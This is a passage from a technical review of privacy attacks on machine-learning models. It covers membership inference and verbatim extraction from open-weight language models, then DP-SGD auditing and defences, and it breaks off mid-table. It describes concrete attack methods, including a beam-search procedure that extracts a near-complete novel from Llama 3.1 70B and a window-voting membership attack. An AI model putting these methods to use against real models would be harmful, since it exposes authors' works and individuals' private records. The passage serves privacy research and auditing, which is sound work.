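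## What can be recovered from open-weight language models

The best reconstructions of training images came from networks trained on a few hundred examples. Developers train large language models on billions or trillions of words, so an ordinary passage affects the weights much less. But a language model outputs text, so if it has memorised a passage, an attacker may only need to type the opening words to get the rest.

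### Why membership is hard to detect

Developers usually make only about one pass through a language model's text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but they may make dozens of passes through a small image classifier's training set.

Early attacks on pretrained models did little better than guessing. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights. The best overall compared the model's loss on a text with that of another language model. On Wikipedia articles, it had an AUC of 0.579 against the largest Pythia model. Except on computer code, no attack reached 0.6. The attacks tended to work best early in training, when the model had seen little text for its size. On another set of models, they worked better the more times a model had been trained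 on its data.

The distinction between members and non-members is also unclear, because people quote each other, reuse stock phrases and copy whole paragraphs. In Wikipedia articles held out of Pythia's training set, about a third of all seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in the training data, and for computer code the share was 77%. When Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members that overlapped little with the training data, the AUC of one attack on the same model rose from 0.51 to 0.79 for medical papers.

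Some earlier studies had accidentally overstated how well their attacks worked in a similar way, by taking members from before a model's training cut-off date and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect with Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 and articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of their best attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796. New articles mention new people and events, which are harder to predict with an older model, so the attack was partly detecting when a text was written.

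Exact membership may also be the wrong thing to look for. If a company's memo says "Product launch in Q2, 2025", a paraphrase would be just as useful to a rival. But when Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the attacks almost never flagged the altered text as a member. An attacker with a slightly inaccurate copy of a document could therefore conclude that the model was not trained on anything like it.

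### A much stronger attack

None of these five attacks used reference models trained for the purpose, so the poor results might have been due to weaknesses in the attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA, which compares a model's loss on a text with that of reference models trained with and without that text. They trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion weights, with the largest trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text.

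With 128 reference models per attack, LiRA clearly beat guessing. But when the target had made one pass through the amount of text usually recommended for its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the model with a billion weights had an AUC of only 0.553. The larger models also had more training text, so this doesn't mean that larger models are safer. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones leaked more.

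The attack worked better overall on models trained on repeated data. Against a model with 44 million weights, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half the data, which kept the total amount of text the same. For a model with 140 million weights, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. At very low false-positive rates, though, the attack sometimes found fewer members after more passes, so the higher AUC didn't come from more certain identifications.

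Even the texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data were often not in it. Half of the candidate texts were in the training data, as were 713 of the 1,000 that LiRA ranked highest for the 140-million-weight model. If only one candidate in a hundred had been in the training data, then at the same error rates about 2.4% of the top-ranked texts would have been.

This is good evidence for the sceptics' view of typical pretraining text. But it covers only models of up to a billion weights, and the AUC varied too irregularly with size to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger.

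### Reading a passage's probability from the weights

Researchers usually test extraction by giving a model the start of a training text and checking whether it continues word for word. A single try can miss memorized text, because language models normally choose each token partly at random. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the exact chance that a model would produce a given passage.

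They took 100 tokens from a book, used the first 50 as the opening and treated the other 50 as the target. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If t₁ to t₅₀ are the target tokens, the probability of the whole target is

$$p = \Pr[t_1 \mid \text{opening}] \times \Pr[t_2 \mid \text{opening}, t_1] \times \dots \times \Pr[t_{50} \mid \text{opening}, t_1, \dots, t_{49}]$$

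Someone with the weights can compute all 50 factors by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text. The researchers assumed a common way of generating text, in which the model picks each token from the 40 most likely.

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability p of only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model hardly ever predicts 50 tokens in a row that well unless it has memorised them.

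The chance that a passage appears at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance. To reach 99%, the attacker needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}600$$

For a passage with p = 0.5, seven attempts are enough. Beam search, a less random method, follows several promising continuations at once and outputs the likeliest. Cooper and colleagues note that it can sometimes produce a passage with p near 0.001 on the first try.

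An attacker with 4,600 different continuations would still have to work out which one is real, an objection Domingo-Ferrer raised about reconstructed faces. With the weights, the attacker could rank the continuations by probability. A probability of 0.1% is very high for a 50-token sequence, so a memorised passage would probably rank near the top, although stock phrases and legal notices would too.

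To check whether high probabilities came from training, Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. Their threshold for memorisation, one in a thousand, is therefore very conservative and probably misses some memorised text.

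### Some books are stored almost whole

The main experiment covered 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers selected half of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including famous books and books by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and measured how much of the text fell inside at least one extractable target.

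The table shows how much of each of two books could be extracted at different levels of p. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
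| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had also memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. But the results for most of the 200 books were closer to those for *Sandman Slim*. Models of similar size differed widely. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% from a DeepSeek model and 6% from a Qwen model, both made by Chinese developers.

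Longer prompts can extract more memorised text from a model. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B when the prompt was 50 tokens of the book, and nearly 80% when it was 800 tokens. Tests with short prompts can therefore badly underestimate what a model has memorised, although some passages could not be extracted at any prompt length tested.

Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* in a single run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, feeding the model only its own recent output. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

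This rules out the claim that language models store only general patterns. It is weaker evidence about private records, because famous books are widely quoted and copied online, whereas a patient's letter may appear in the training data once. The passages of *Beloved* that models from several companies had memorised were famous quotations with many copies online. Popularity doesn't fully explain memorisation, though, and Cooper and colleagues say researchers don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

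Duplication also weakens the protection that added noise provides. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each document would give no real protection to a novel with hundreds of copies in the training data, because under group privacy the guarantee weakens with each copy.

### Why both results can be true

Membership attacks perform poorly on the average text, yet some models can reproduce an entire novel. The difference is partly because averages obscure the exceptional texts that a model has memorised well. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* almost completely, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages could be extracted from it.

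Membership inference depends on how much one record changed the model, whereas extraction depends on how likely the trained model is to produce the text. Suppose that training on a 50-token passage raises the probability of each token from 20% to 21%. The whole passage becomes about 11 times as likely, which could be a useful sign of membership. But its probability is still only about one in 10³⁴, far too low for the model to produce it in practice. Consistent with this, Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members that LiRA had correctly identified and found that the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

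The reverse can happen with text that has many copies. If a thousand websites quote a speech, a model may be able to reproduce it exactly. Removing one of those pages from the training set would hardly change the model, so a membership test on that page would find nothing. A developer therefore can't take a weak result from either a membership test or an extraction attempt as evidence that the other will fail.

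The studies also used different models. Pythia 12B, the largest model Duan and colleagues tested, had memorised hardly any of *Harry Potter*, so we can infer little about Llama 3.1 70B from the near-random results for Pythia.

### Why fine-tuned models leak more

A hospital would more likely fine-tune a public language model on its own records than pretrain one. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised dataset. Text used this way lacks most of what protects pretraining text, because the dataset may have only thousands of records, the developer usually goes through it several times, and no later text overwrites it. The attacker can also use the original public model as an excellent reference model.

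Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compared a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, token by token, before and after fine-tuning it for three passes on 10,000 texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on other texts of the same kind. The gap is small because most of the improvement came from learning the subject. Technical terms that appeared throughout the dataset became much easier to predict in every text, whether or not the model had trained on it.

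These terms can dominate the average. If the loss on a 100-token non-member falls by 10 on one technical term and moves slightly up or down at random on the rest, its average loss falls by about 0.1. The average falls by the same amount in a member where the loss on every token falls by 0.1, so an attack that uses the average can't distinguish the two texts.

Their attack counts how often the loss falls and ignores by how much:

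1. Compute the loss on every token of the candidate text, under both the original and the fine-tuned model.
2. Slide a window of a few tokens along the text.
3. At each position, record a vote for membership if the total loss in the window is lower under the fine-tuned model.
4. Calculate the share of windows that voted for membership.
5. Repeat with windows of other sizes and average the shares.

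In the example, every window in the member text counts toward membership, compared with only about half of the windows in the non-member text, excluding the few that contain the technical term.

Across 11 datasets, the attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of 13 others. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2%. If 1% of candidates are members, a positive result from this attack raises the probability of membership to about 13%. The attacker needs only the two models and doesn't have to train any others.

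Chen and colleagues also avoided the problem with dates. They included a classifier based only on which words a text contained, not on the model. Its AUC was about 0.5 on the datasets where they report it in detail, so members and non-members didn't differ in any obvious way. Six of the 11 datasets contain text written by another language model, which may not leak at the same rate as human writing.

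Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Enron emails with very little noise and measured leakage by the change in a text's total log-probability. This measure is close to the averaging that the window attack improves on, so their low scores for real emails, which are part of the case for light noise, may understate the leak.

### Looking inside the model

Two other attacks from 2026 use the model's internal workings, which only someone with the weights can inspect freely. Both have AUCs close to 1 on some tests, but those results could have other explanations.

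In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on question-and-answer pairs. To test whether a model had been trained on a candidate pair, they took a single training step that raised its loss on that pair. Before and after the step, they recorded the loss, the score of the correct answer and a summary of the model's internal activity. A simple classifier then predicted membership from these numbers. The internal summary usually changed less for pairs the model had been trained on. AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.9998.

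However, many of the non-members were questions with deliberately wrong answers, and others were about events after the model's original training. Even a model that had never been fine-tuned would treat "Paris" and "Lyon" differently as answers to "What is the capital of France?" The attack may therefore be partly detecting whether an answer is true or familiar. A better test would fine-tune on a random half of a set of true facts and use the other half as non-members. Ranjan and colleagues expect differential privacy to weaken their attack.

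*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a language model draws on the others. It measures how attention patterns change from layer to layer, and how they shift when the attacker deletes or replaces words or adds an unrelated opening. The attacker trains a small network to recognise members from these measurements, which requires some texts whose membership is already known.

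The attacks targeted publicly released models without further fine-tuning, so the results aren't evidence about fine-tuning. With a Llama 2 model and very short passages, the AUC reached 0.996 on WikiMIA, a benchmark that separates members from non-members by date. On tests built from Pythia's own training collection, the AUC was at most 0.74 for Wikipedia and 0.71 for general web pages.

Those lower figures still beat the other attacks' results in the comparison, and the AUC was 0.95 or more for medical papers. But on the same papers, the simple attack based on how well the model predicts a text had an AUC of about 0.69, while a nearly identical attack scored about 0.5 in Duan and colleagues' tests of Pythia on medical papers. The non-members here were probably already easier to distinguish from members. Attention may well carry extra information about membership, but estimating how much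 fairly would require members and non-members from a random split.

Zaree and colleagues also used their score to pick out memorised text from 14,000 continuations by GPT-2. The score had a correlation of 0.48 with actual similarity to the source text, compared with 0.32 for the best older score. One of the top-ranked examples was an alphabetical list of countries, which contains nothing private and which a model can produce without having memorised a particular document.

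### Finding similar text from the change in the weights

An attacker who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can also subtract one from the other to find the overall direction in which the fine-tuning data moved the model. Text comes in separate tokens, so the attacker can't adjust it gradually as Haim and colleagues adjusted pixels. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, instead searched a public collection for texts that would move the original model in the same direction.

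With θ₀ for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones and ℓ for the loss, they look for a set of texts B with a large value of

$$\sum_{x \in B} \big(-\nabla \ell(\theta_0, x)\big) \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The part in large brackets is the direction in which training on text x would push the weights. The method works as follows:

1. If the model is a classifier, use the fine-tuned version to label every public text.
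2. Compute each text's gradient for the last layer only, and compress it to a few thousand numbers.
3. Add texts to the set one at a time, choosing the one that best improves the combined direction.
4. Train a new model on the chosen texts.

The third step matters because the texts with the best individual scores tend to be nearly identical. The method also uses weights at points between the original and fine-tuned models, since the gradients change during training.

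One test used GPT-2 fine-tuned on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four categories. The attacker chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which were in AG News. A model trained on those 1,000 classified news with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On film reviews, the gap from the real data was wider, with 64% accuracy compared with 81%.

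In a test of text prediction with MSMARCO, a collection of web documents, the method reduced the perplexity of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data. For a smaller Llama model, picking the passages with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, almost as good as the method's 2.61.

The attacker in these experiments found useful text but recovered no training records. The method can only choose from text the attacker already has, and the chosen text didn't closely resemble the real data. Measured by distance in meaning, random passages were 1.11 from AG News and the chosen ones 1.07. In a separate check, replacing the chosen passages with the real ones reduced the distance to about 0.69. A rival could use the chosen text to build a competing classifier without paying for the original data. Someone studying a hospital's model might learn what kind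 of notes it was fine-tuned on, but not what any patient's note says.

Noise added during training isn't designed to stop an attacker from searching a public collection for documents like the training data, because the search relies on what many records have in common. The risk to individuals grows if copies of the real records have leaked into that collection. Morris and colleagues found that their results improved as the share of leaked records rose, which suggests that an attacker might be able to pick out the real training data from other documents. In that case the attacker already has the records and learns which ones the developer used, which is a form of membership inference.

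## Whether publishing only the final weights makes the noise go further

The proof behind DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the weights after every training step, but someone who downloads a model normally sees only the final weights. If hiding the earlier weights helps protect the training data, the ε that developers calculate overstates the leak, and they could get the same protection with less noise.

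The rest of the calculation can't be tightened much. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports attacks on ordinary datasets that nearly reach the proven limit when the attacker sees every update. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, conclude from such results that a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy has to come from assuming a weaker attacker. An attacker who sees only the final weights is an obvious candidate.

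### How later noise can hide an earlier step

Suppose a model has a single weight, and each training step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. One record takes part only in the first step, where it moves the weight by 1. For an attacker who sees the weight after that step, μ is 1. After 25 steps, if the record's presence doesn't change the other records' gradients, the shift is still 1 but the standard deviation of the total noise has grown to √25 = 5, so μ is 0.2 for an attacker who sees only the final weight. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the highest possible true-positive rate falls from 1.8% to 0.19%.

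Publishing only the final weights gives no extra protection to a record used in all 25 steps. The record moves the weight by 25 in total against noise of 5, so μ is 5, the same as for an attacker who sees every step. Hiding the earlier weights helps only when steps that don't use the record add noise on top of its contribution.

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) turned this idea into a proof for strongly convex losses, which have a single valley that curves upwards at some minimum rate. Logistic regression with a weight penalty has such a loss. In the paper's analysis, a step that uses the record adds a fixed amount to the privacy loss, and a step that doesn't use it shrinks the privacy loss. The total therefore levels off, whereas under the usual accounting it keeps growing with every pass through the data. The improvement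 is small if training needs only a few passes.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the loss levels off for merely convex losses too, if they are smooth and the developer keeps the weights inside a region of width D. Let L be the greatest length of a record's gradient, ν the standard deviation of the noise on each average gradient, T the number of steps and η the learning rate. For small ε, and up to a constant factor,

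$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{L}{n\nu}\sqrt{\min\Big(T,\ \frac{Dn}{L\eta}\Big)\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

The threshold Dn/(Lη) is roughly the number of steps it takes for two training runs that differ in one record to drift to opposite ends of the region. A record enters a batch of b with probability b/n and then moves the weights by about ηL/b, so the runs drift apart by at most ηL/n per step on average. The proof uses only one fact about the steps before the last Dn/(Lη), which is that they leave the two runs at most D apart. The noise added in the last steps then has to hide both that gap and the record's effect during those steps.

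With 10,000 records, batches of 100, L = 1, η = 1 and D = 10, the threshold is 100,000 steps, or 1,000 passes. A developer who trained for 4,000 passes would get about half the ε that the usual accounting gives. A weight penalty makes the threshold far lower. For the earlier logistic regression with λ = 0.01, it is roughly 26 steps times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of records.

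### Why the proof doesn't cover neural networks

On a smooth convex loss, a small enough gradient step never moves two sets of weights further apart, so the noise has to hide a gap that isn't growing. A neural network's loss isn't convex and has ridges between valleys. If one record moves the weights across a ridge, every later step can widen the gap, as in the earlier example where one record decided whether a weight ended near −1 or +1. Altschuler and Talwar think that extending their result to such losses would need new techniques, if the result holds for them at all.

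The theory can still help a developer who freezes a public model and trains only a final linear layer on private records, because that layer's loss is convex. For full networks, researchers have mostly tested whether publishing only the final weights helps by attacking models trained with DP-SGD.

### How a privacy audit works

An audit measures how much a training procedure gives away about one planted record:

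1. Choose a canary and a training set that doesn't contain it.
2. Train many models with DP-SGD, half with the canary and half without.
3. Run a membership attack on each finished model, and count how often it answers "member" in each half.
4. Work out the worst error rates that are compatible with those counts. Auditors usually do this with Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for proportions.
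5. Find the smallest ε that would allow an attack with those error rates.

Suppose an auditor trains 100 models with the canary and 100 without it, and the attack classifies the canary as a member for 60 of the first group and 5 of the second. If these rates were exact, the true-positive rate would be 12 times the false-positive rate, so ε would be at least ln 12, or about 2.5. But with so few models, the 95% confidence intervals allow a true-positive rate as low as 49.7% and a false-positive rate as high as 11.3%. The audit therefore shows only that ε is at least ln(49.7/11.3), or about 1.5. With 5,000 models and the same success rates, it would show that ε is at least about 2.3. Even a perfect attack on 200 models can't establish a lower bound above 3.3, because a false-positive rate of 3.6% could still produce no false positives in 100 runs.

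Auditors get larger values of ε by assuming that the two error rates follow the μ curve. With the same worst-case rates of 49.7% and 11.3%, μ must be at least about 1.2, which corresponds to an ε of about 5.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The increase from 1.5 to 5.4 comes from extrapolating from the measured error rates to much lower ones. The assumption is justified if the attacker sees every step and every record takes part in every step. Modi and colleagues give a two-step example in which it fails for an attacker who sees only the final result.

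They also criticise the common practice of choosing the attack's threshold on the same models used for the audit. With separate models for the two tasks, the values for DP-SGD were often three to ten times smaller. The next two audits used both shortcuts, so their values aren't strict lower limits on ε.

### What audits of the final weights found

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, planted a blank image in a training set and used the finished model's loss on it as the attack score. Earlier audits started training from random weights. Annamalai and De Cristofaro instead started from weights pretrained, without noise, on other images of the same kind. The model then already handles the ordinary records well, so their gradients are small and the blank image stands out. The table gives the measured ε, averaged over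 five audits of 200 models each.

| Proven ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, trained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

The attacker saw only the final model in every column, so the large gaps in the random-start columns came at least partly from the starting weights, not only from hiding the training steps. Starting from trained weights is also realistic for a developer who fine-tunes a public model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute the low values at small ε to the small number of models.

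They also trained only the final layer of a public image model. For a proven ε of 10, they report a measured value of 9.33 in their results section but 8.30 in their introduction. The loss here is convex, but the result doesn't contradict Altschuler and Talwar, whose tighter privacy bound applies only when the weights are confined to a region and training continues past the threshold.

These audits used every record at every step, which is when hiding the earlier weights should help least. Cebere and colleagues varied how often the canary appeared. Their canary was a gradient of the full clipping length, all of it in one randomly chosen weight, so they didn't have to find an image that produces a large gradient throughout training. The attacker checked how far that weight had moved by the end of training.

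Each experiment used 5,000 small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The canary gradient always appeared 250 times, so the proven ε stayed the same, but training lasted 250, 1,250 or 6,250 steps. When the gradient appeared at every step, the measured ε matched the proven one, and hiding the earlier weights gave no extra protection. When it appeared at every fifth step, the measured ε was below the proven one, and at every twenty-fifth step it was lower still.

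The one-weight model predicts this pattern. The canary's total shift is the same in all three cases, but five times as many steps add √5 times as much noise, so μ falls to 45% of its original value. With 25 times as many steps, it falls to 20%. In ordinary training, a record appears in perhaps one step in a hundred, so the same noise could protect it substantially more when only the final weights are published. But the attack used only the canary's direct effect on one weight, and a record can also change the gradients that other records produce later.

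### Loss functions built to remember

To find out how strong that indirect effect could be, Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, designed a loss function that keeps a running total of the evidence in the higher digits of a model's only weight. At each step, the other records' gradients add to that total a measure of how strongly the latest noisy value suggests that the canary was in the batch. If the total so far is 1.37 and the latest noisy value is 2.4, the weight is 1,372.4. Rounding to the nearest ten gives 1,370, which is the total times 1,000, and the remainder, 2.4, is the latest noisy value. The final weight therefore contains nearly all the evidence from every step.

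Clipping limits how much each record can change the weights, so the scheme needs a huge dataset whose records together make the required change. Annamalai used ten billion identical records and one canary. Over 10,000 runs, the measured ε matched the proven ε at values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, even when the canary had only a 1% chance of entering each batch. Annamalai didn't calculate confidence intervals, but the match should be close because of how the scheme is constructed.

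Cebere and colleagues built a simpler example in which the canary appears only in the first step. The later gradients depend on which side of a threshold the weight is on. When batches were large relative to the noise, 25 steps did nothing to hide the canary. With small batches and strong noise, the leak shrank but levelled off above zero. In a convex problem, it would have kept shrinking towards zero.

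Nobody would train a useful model with either loss function, but they matter because DP-SGD's guarantee holds for every loss function. A theorem that general therefore cannot give a smaller ε for publishing only the final weights. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses developers use have some property that would allow a smaller ε. In the simpler example, hiding the earlier steps helped only when the noise was strong relative to the batch, which is also discouraging for supporters of very light noise.

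### Filtering out suspicious records

Modi and colleagues tried to lower the measured ε by changing the training. After each pass through the data, their version of DP-SGD permanently removes the records with the most unusual gradients. In the main experiments, they judged how unusual a gradient was by its largest single entry. They removed five images per class after each pass, which added up to 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

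This filter removes records on the basis of private data, which could easily break a privacy proof, but the proof holds because a record's score depends only on that record and the current noisy model. Suppose one dataset has records with scores 9, 7, 5 and 3, and its neighbour has the same records plus a canary with score 8. Removing the top two leaves 5 and 3 in the first dataset and 7, 5 and 3 in the second. They still differ by one record, so the proof for the next step applies and the proven ε doesn't change.

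The table shows results at a proven ε of 10, with 400 models per audit. Each cell gives the measured ε, followed by accuracy on new images. The third canary lies along the direction in which the training data varies least.

| Canary and dataset | Ordinary DP-SGD | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image, MNIST | 3.71, 98.6% | 0, 97.9% |
| Wrong label, MNIST | 2.45, 98.6% | 0.69, 97.9% |
| Low-variance direction, CIFAR-10 | 2.93, 71.0% | 0, 70.9% |
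| Image altered to fool the model, CIFAR-10 | 1.14, 70.8% | 0.07, 70.1% |

Modi and colleagues suggest either that filtered training may leak much less than the proof allows or that current audits may miss the remaining leak. The audits are imprecise. For the blank MNIST image, choosing the threshold on separate models and dropping the μ-curve assumption reduced the value for ordinary DP-SGD from 3.71 to 0.18, so a strict audit barely detected the canary even without the filter. With 1,000 models, the strict audit gave 0.89 without the filter and 0 with it, which is better evidence of a real difference.

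They also tried to design an image that would evade the filter. The filter removed the original image after about six passes on average, while the best redesigned image lasted about 17 of the 100 passes. Without the filter, the redesigned image was harder to detect than the original, with a measured ε of 1.96 compared with 2.45. With the filter, its measured ε was 0.

Attackers who could insert gradients directly did much better. In one test, Modi and colleagues inserted 500 identical gradients just small enough to escape removal, and the measured ε for the whole group was 27.3 with or without the filter. In another, they inserted 500 gradients pointing one way and 600 slightly smaller ones pointing the other way to cancel them out. The filter removed the first group and exposed the second, raising the group's measured ε from 4.4 to 27.3. A proven ε of 10 applies to one record, so these group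 values don't contradict it. The researchers also tried the cancelling attack with real inputs, but couldn't control the gradients well enough to reproduce it.

A single crafted gradient might also evade the filter. The inserted gradients were concentrated in one weight, which gave them a large maximum entry. If an attacker spread a gradient of the same length evenly over a million weights, its largest entry would be a thousandth of that length, and the filter would probably keep it. DP-SGD's noise is equally strong in every direction, so an attacker who knew the spread-out gradient's direction could detect it as easily as a concentrated one. The filter's protection may therefore depend on real records being unable to produce such gradients throughout training.

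The canary results also don't show how well the filter protects the other training images. Modi and colleagues checked the model's loss on those images and found that it revealed much less about any of them than it had about the canary without the filter. But every model was trained on those images, and only the canary's inclusion varied, so the test doesn't measure how easily an attacker could detect one of them.

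The filter can also remove data about unusual people, which is the data most needed in training. In a test with coloured digits, it removed every example of a colour that made up 0.5% of its class, and between 21% and 28% of the examples when the colour made up 5%.

### What would settle the question

A developer could safely add less noise only with a new proof. The proof would have to rely on a condition that ordinary networks meet and Annamalai's loss function doesn't, such as a limit on how quickly two nearby sets of weights can diverge during training. For filtered training, it would also have to use the fact that the filter removes records with large scores. The current proof shows only that removing them does no harm.

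An audit could settle the question the other way by showing that hiding the earlier weights gives no extra protection in ordinary training. It should use a standard loss, random batches and a real record, start from public weights, and choose its threshold on separate models. Measuring a large ε directly is infeasible. For example, if μ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then ε is 10, and the evidence that determines it would appear by chance in only about one in a billion runs without the canary.

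Auditors can instead compare the attack's true-positive rate with the proven limit at a false-positive rate they can measure. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 10,000 models trained without the canary would give about 100 false positives. The limit at that rate is 37% for μ = 2. Cebere and colleagues' audits of two small networks took about 3,500 GPU hours, so such a test is feasible for small models but not for large language models. An attack that reached 37% would show that hiding the earlier weights hadn't helped in that set-up. If the best attack found only 10% of members, hiding the weights could have helped, or the attack could have been weak.

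## Whether surviving known attacks shows that a model is safe

When an attack fails, either the model leaks very little or the attack is poor. The four camps often accept the same measurements but disagree about which explanation to assume and whose risk counts. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, for example, LiRA correctly flagged about 21 of the 25,000 training images of the best-defended CIFAR-10 model. Sceptics consider this a small leak because it affects fewer than one record in a thousand. Supporters of strict guarantees object that 21 records are still exposed, and expect a better attack to find more. Supporters of light noise would expect a little noise to hide most of the 21. People who prefer to add noise after training would ask how far each record moved the weights, which LiRA doesn't measure.

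### How a test can miss exposed people

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients' records, and a tester runs an attack on those records and 10,000 others to guess which were used in training. One record in every 1,000 is fully exposed, so the attack always classifies ten members and ten non-members correctly. It guesses at random on the rest. On average, it classifies 10,010 of the 20,000 records correctly, or 50.05%.

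Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate barely helps. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack flags the ten exposed members and about ten other members by chance, which gives a true-positive rate of 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. If the hospital trained on another 90,000 patients whose records were safe, the rate would fall to 0.11%, even though the same ten people would be just as exposed.

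Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that tests should measure the risk to the most exposed record. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images, to calculate LiRA's success on each image separately. With one threshold for all images, LiRA detected about 4% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed image, the detection rate was 99.9%. The most exposed images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land).

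Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence, so Aerni and colleagues looked for canaries that would give similar results with 64. They gave 500 images random wrong labels and included each one in the training data of half the models. Other data don't help a model predict a random label, so it can fit the label only by memorising it. On undefended models, LiRA did about as well on these canaries as on the most exposed real image.

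### Five defences tested again

Aerni and colleagues then tested five methods that have no formal guarantee:

- HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the labels in the same order.
- RelaxLoss partly reverses training whenever the loss on a batch falls below a set level.
- SELENA, which Forough and Haddadi also tested, trains a final model to imitate 25 others.
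- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains one model on the private data, uses it to generate synthetic images, and trains a second model only on those.
- Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains most of the network without labels, by teaching it to give altered copies of the same image similar features. Researchers didn't design it as a privacy defence, but some have studied its privacy. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

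They followed four rules, which would make any test of a defence fairer:

1. Adapt the attack to the defence. HAMP scrambles the scores that LiRA relies on, so they used an attack that checks only whether the model labels 18 slightly altered copies of an image correctly. Someone with the weights could simply skip the scrambling. For SSL, they compared the network's internal features for altered copies of an image, since most of the memorisation happens before the model sees any labels. With SimCLR, this found about three times as many members as standard LiRA.
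2. Measure the most exposed records, which differ between defences. SELENA never asks a model about a record it was trained on, but it may ask that model about a near-duplicate, and the answer can reveal the first record's label. Mislabelled canaries had a true-positive rate of 13.8% on their own and 52.7% when the data could also contain a duplicate.
3. Use a low false-positive rate, because members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might check.
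4. Compare defences at equal accuracy. Almost any defence looks useful next to a model ruined by noise. None of the original evaluations of these five methods included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A defence without a guarantee should compete with DP-SGD that has too little noise for a useful guarantee.

The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The third column shows results for standard LiRA on randomly chosen images, as in a conventional evaluation. The last column shows results on canaries, with the adapted attacks for HAMP and SSL.

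| Method | Accuracy | Random images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
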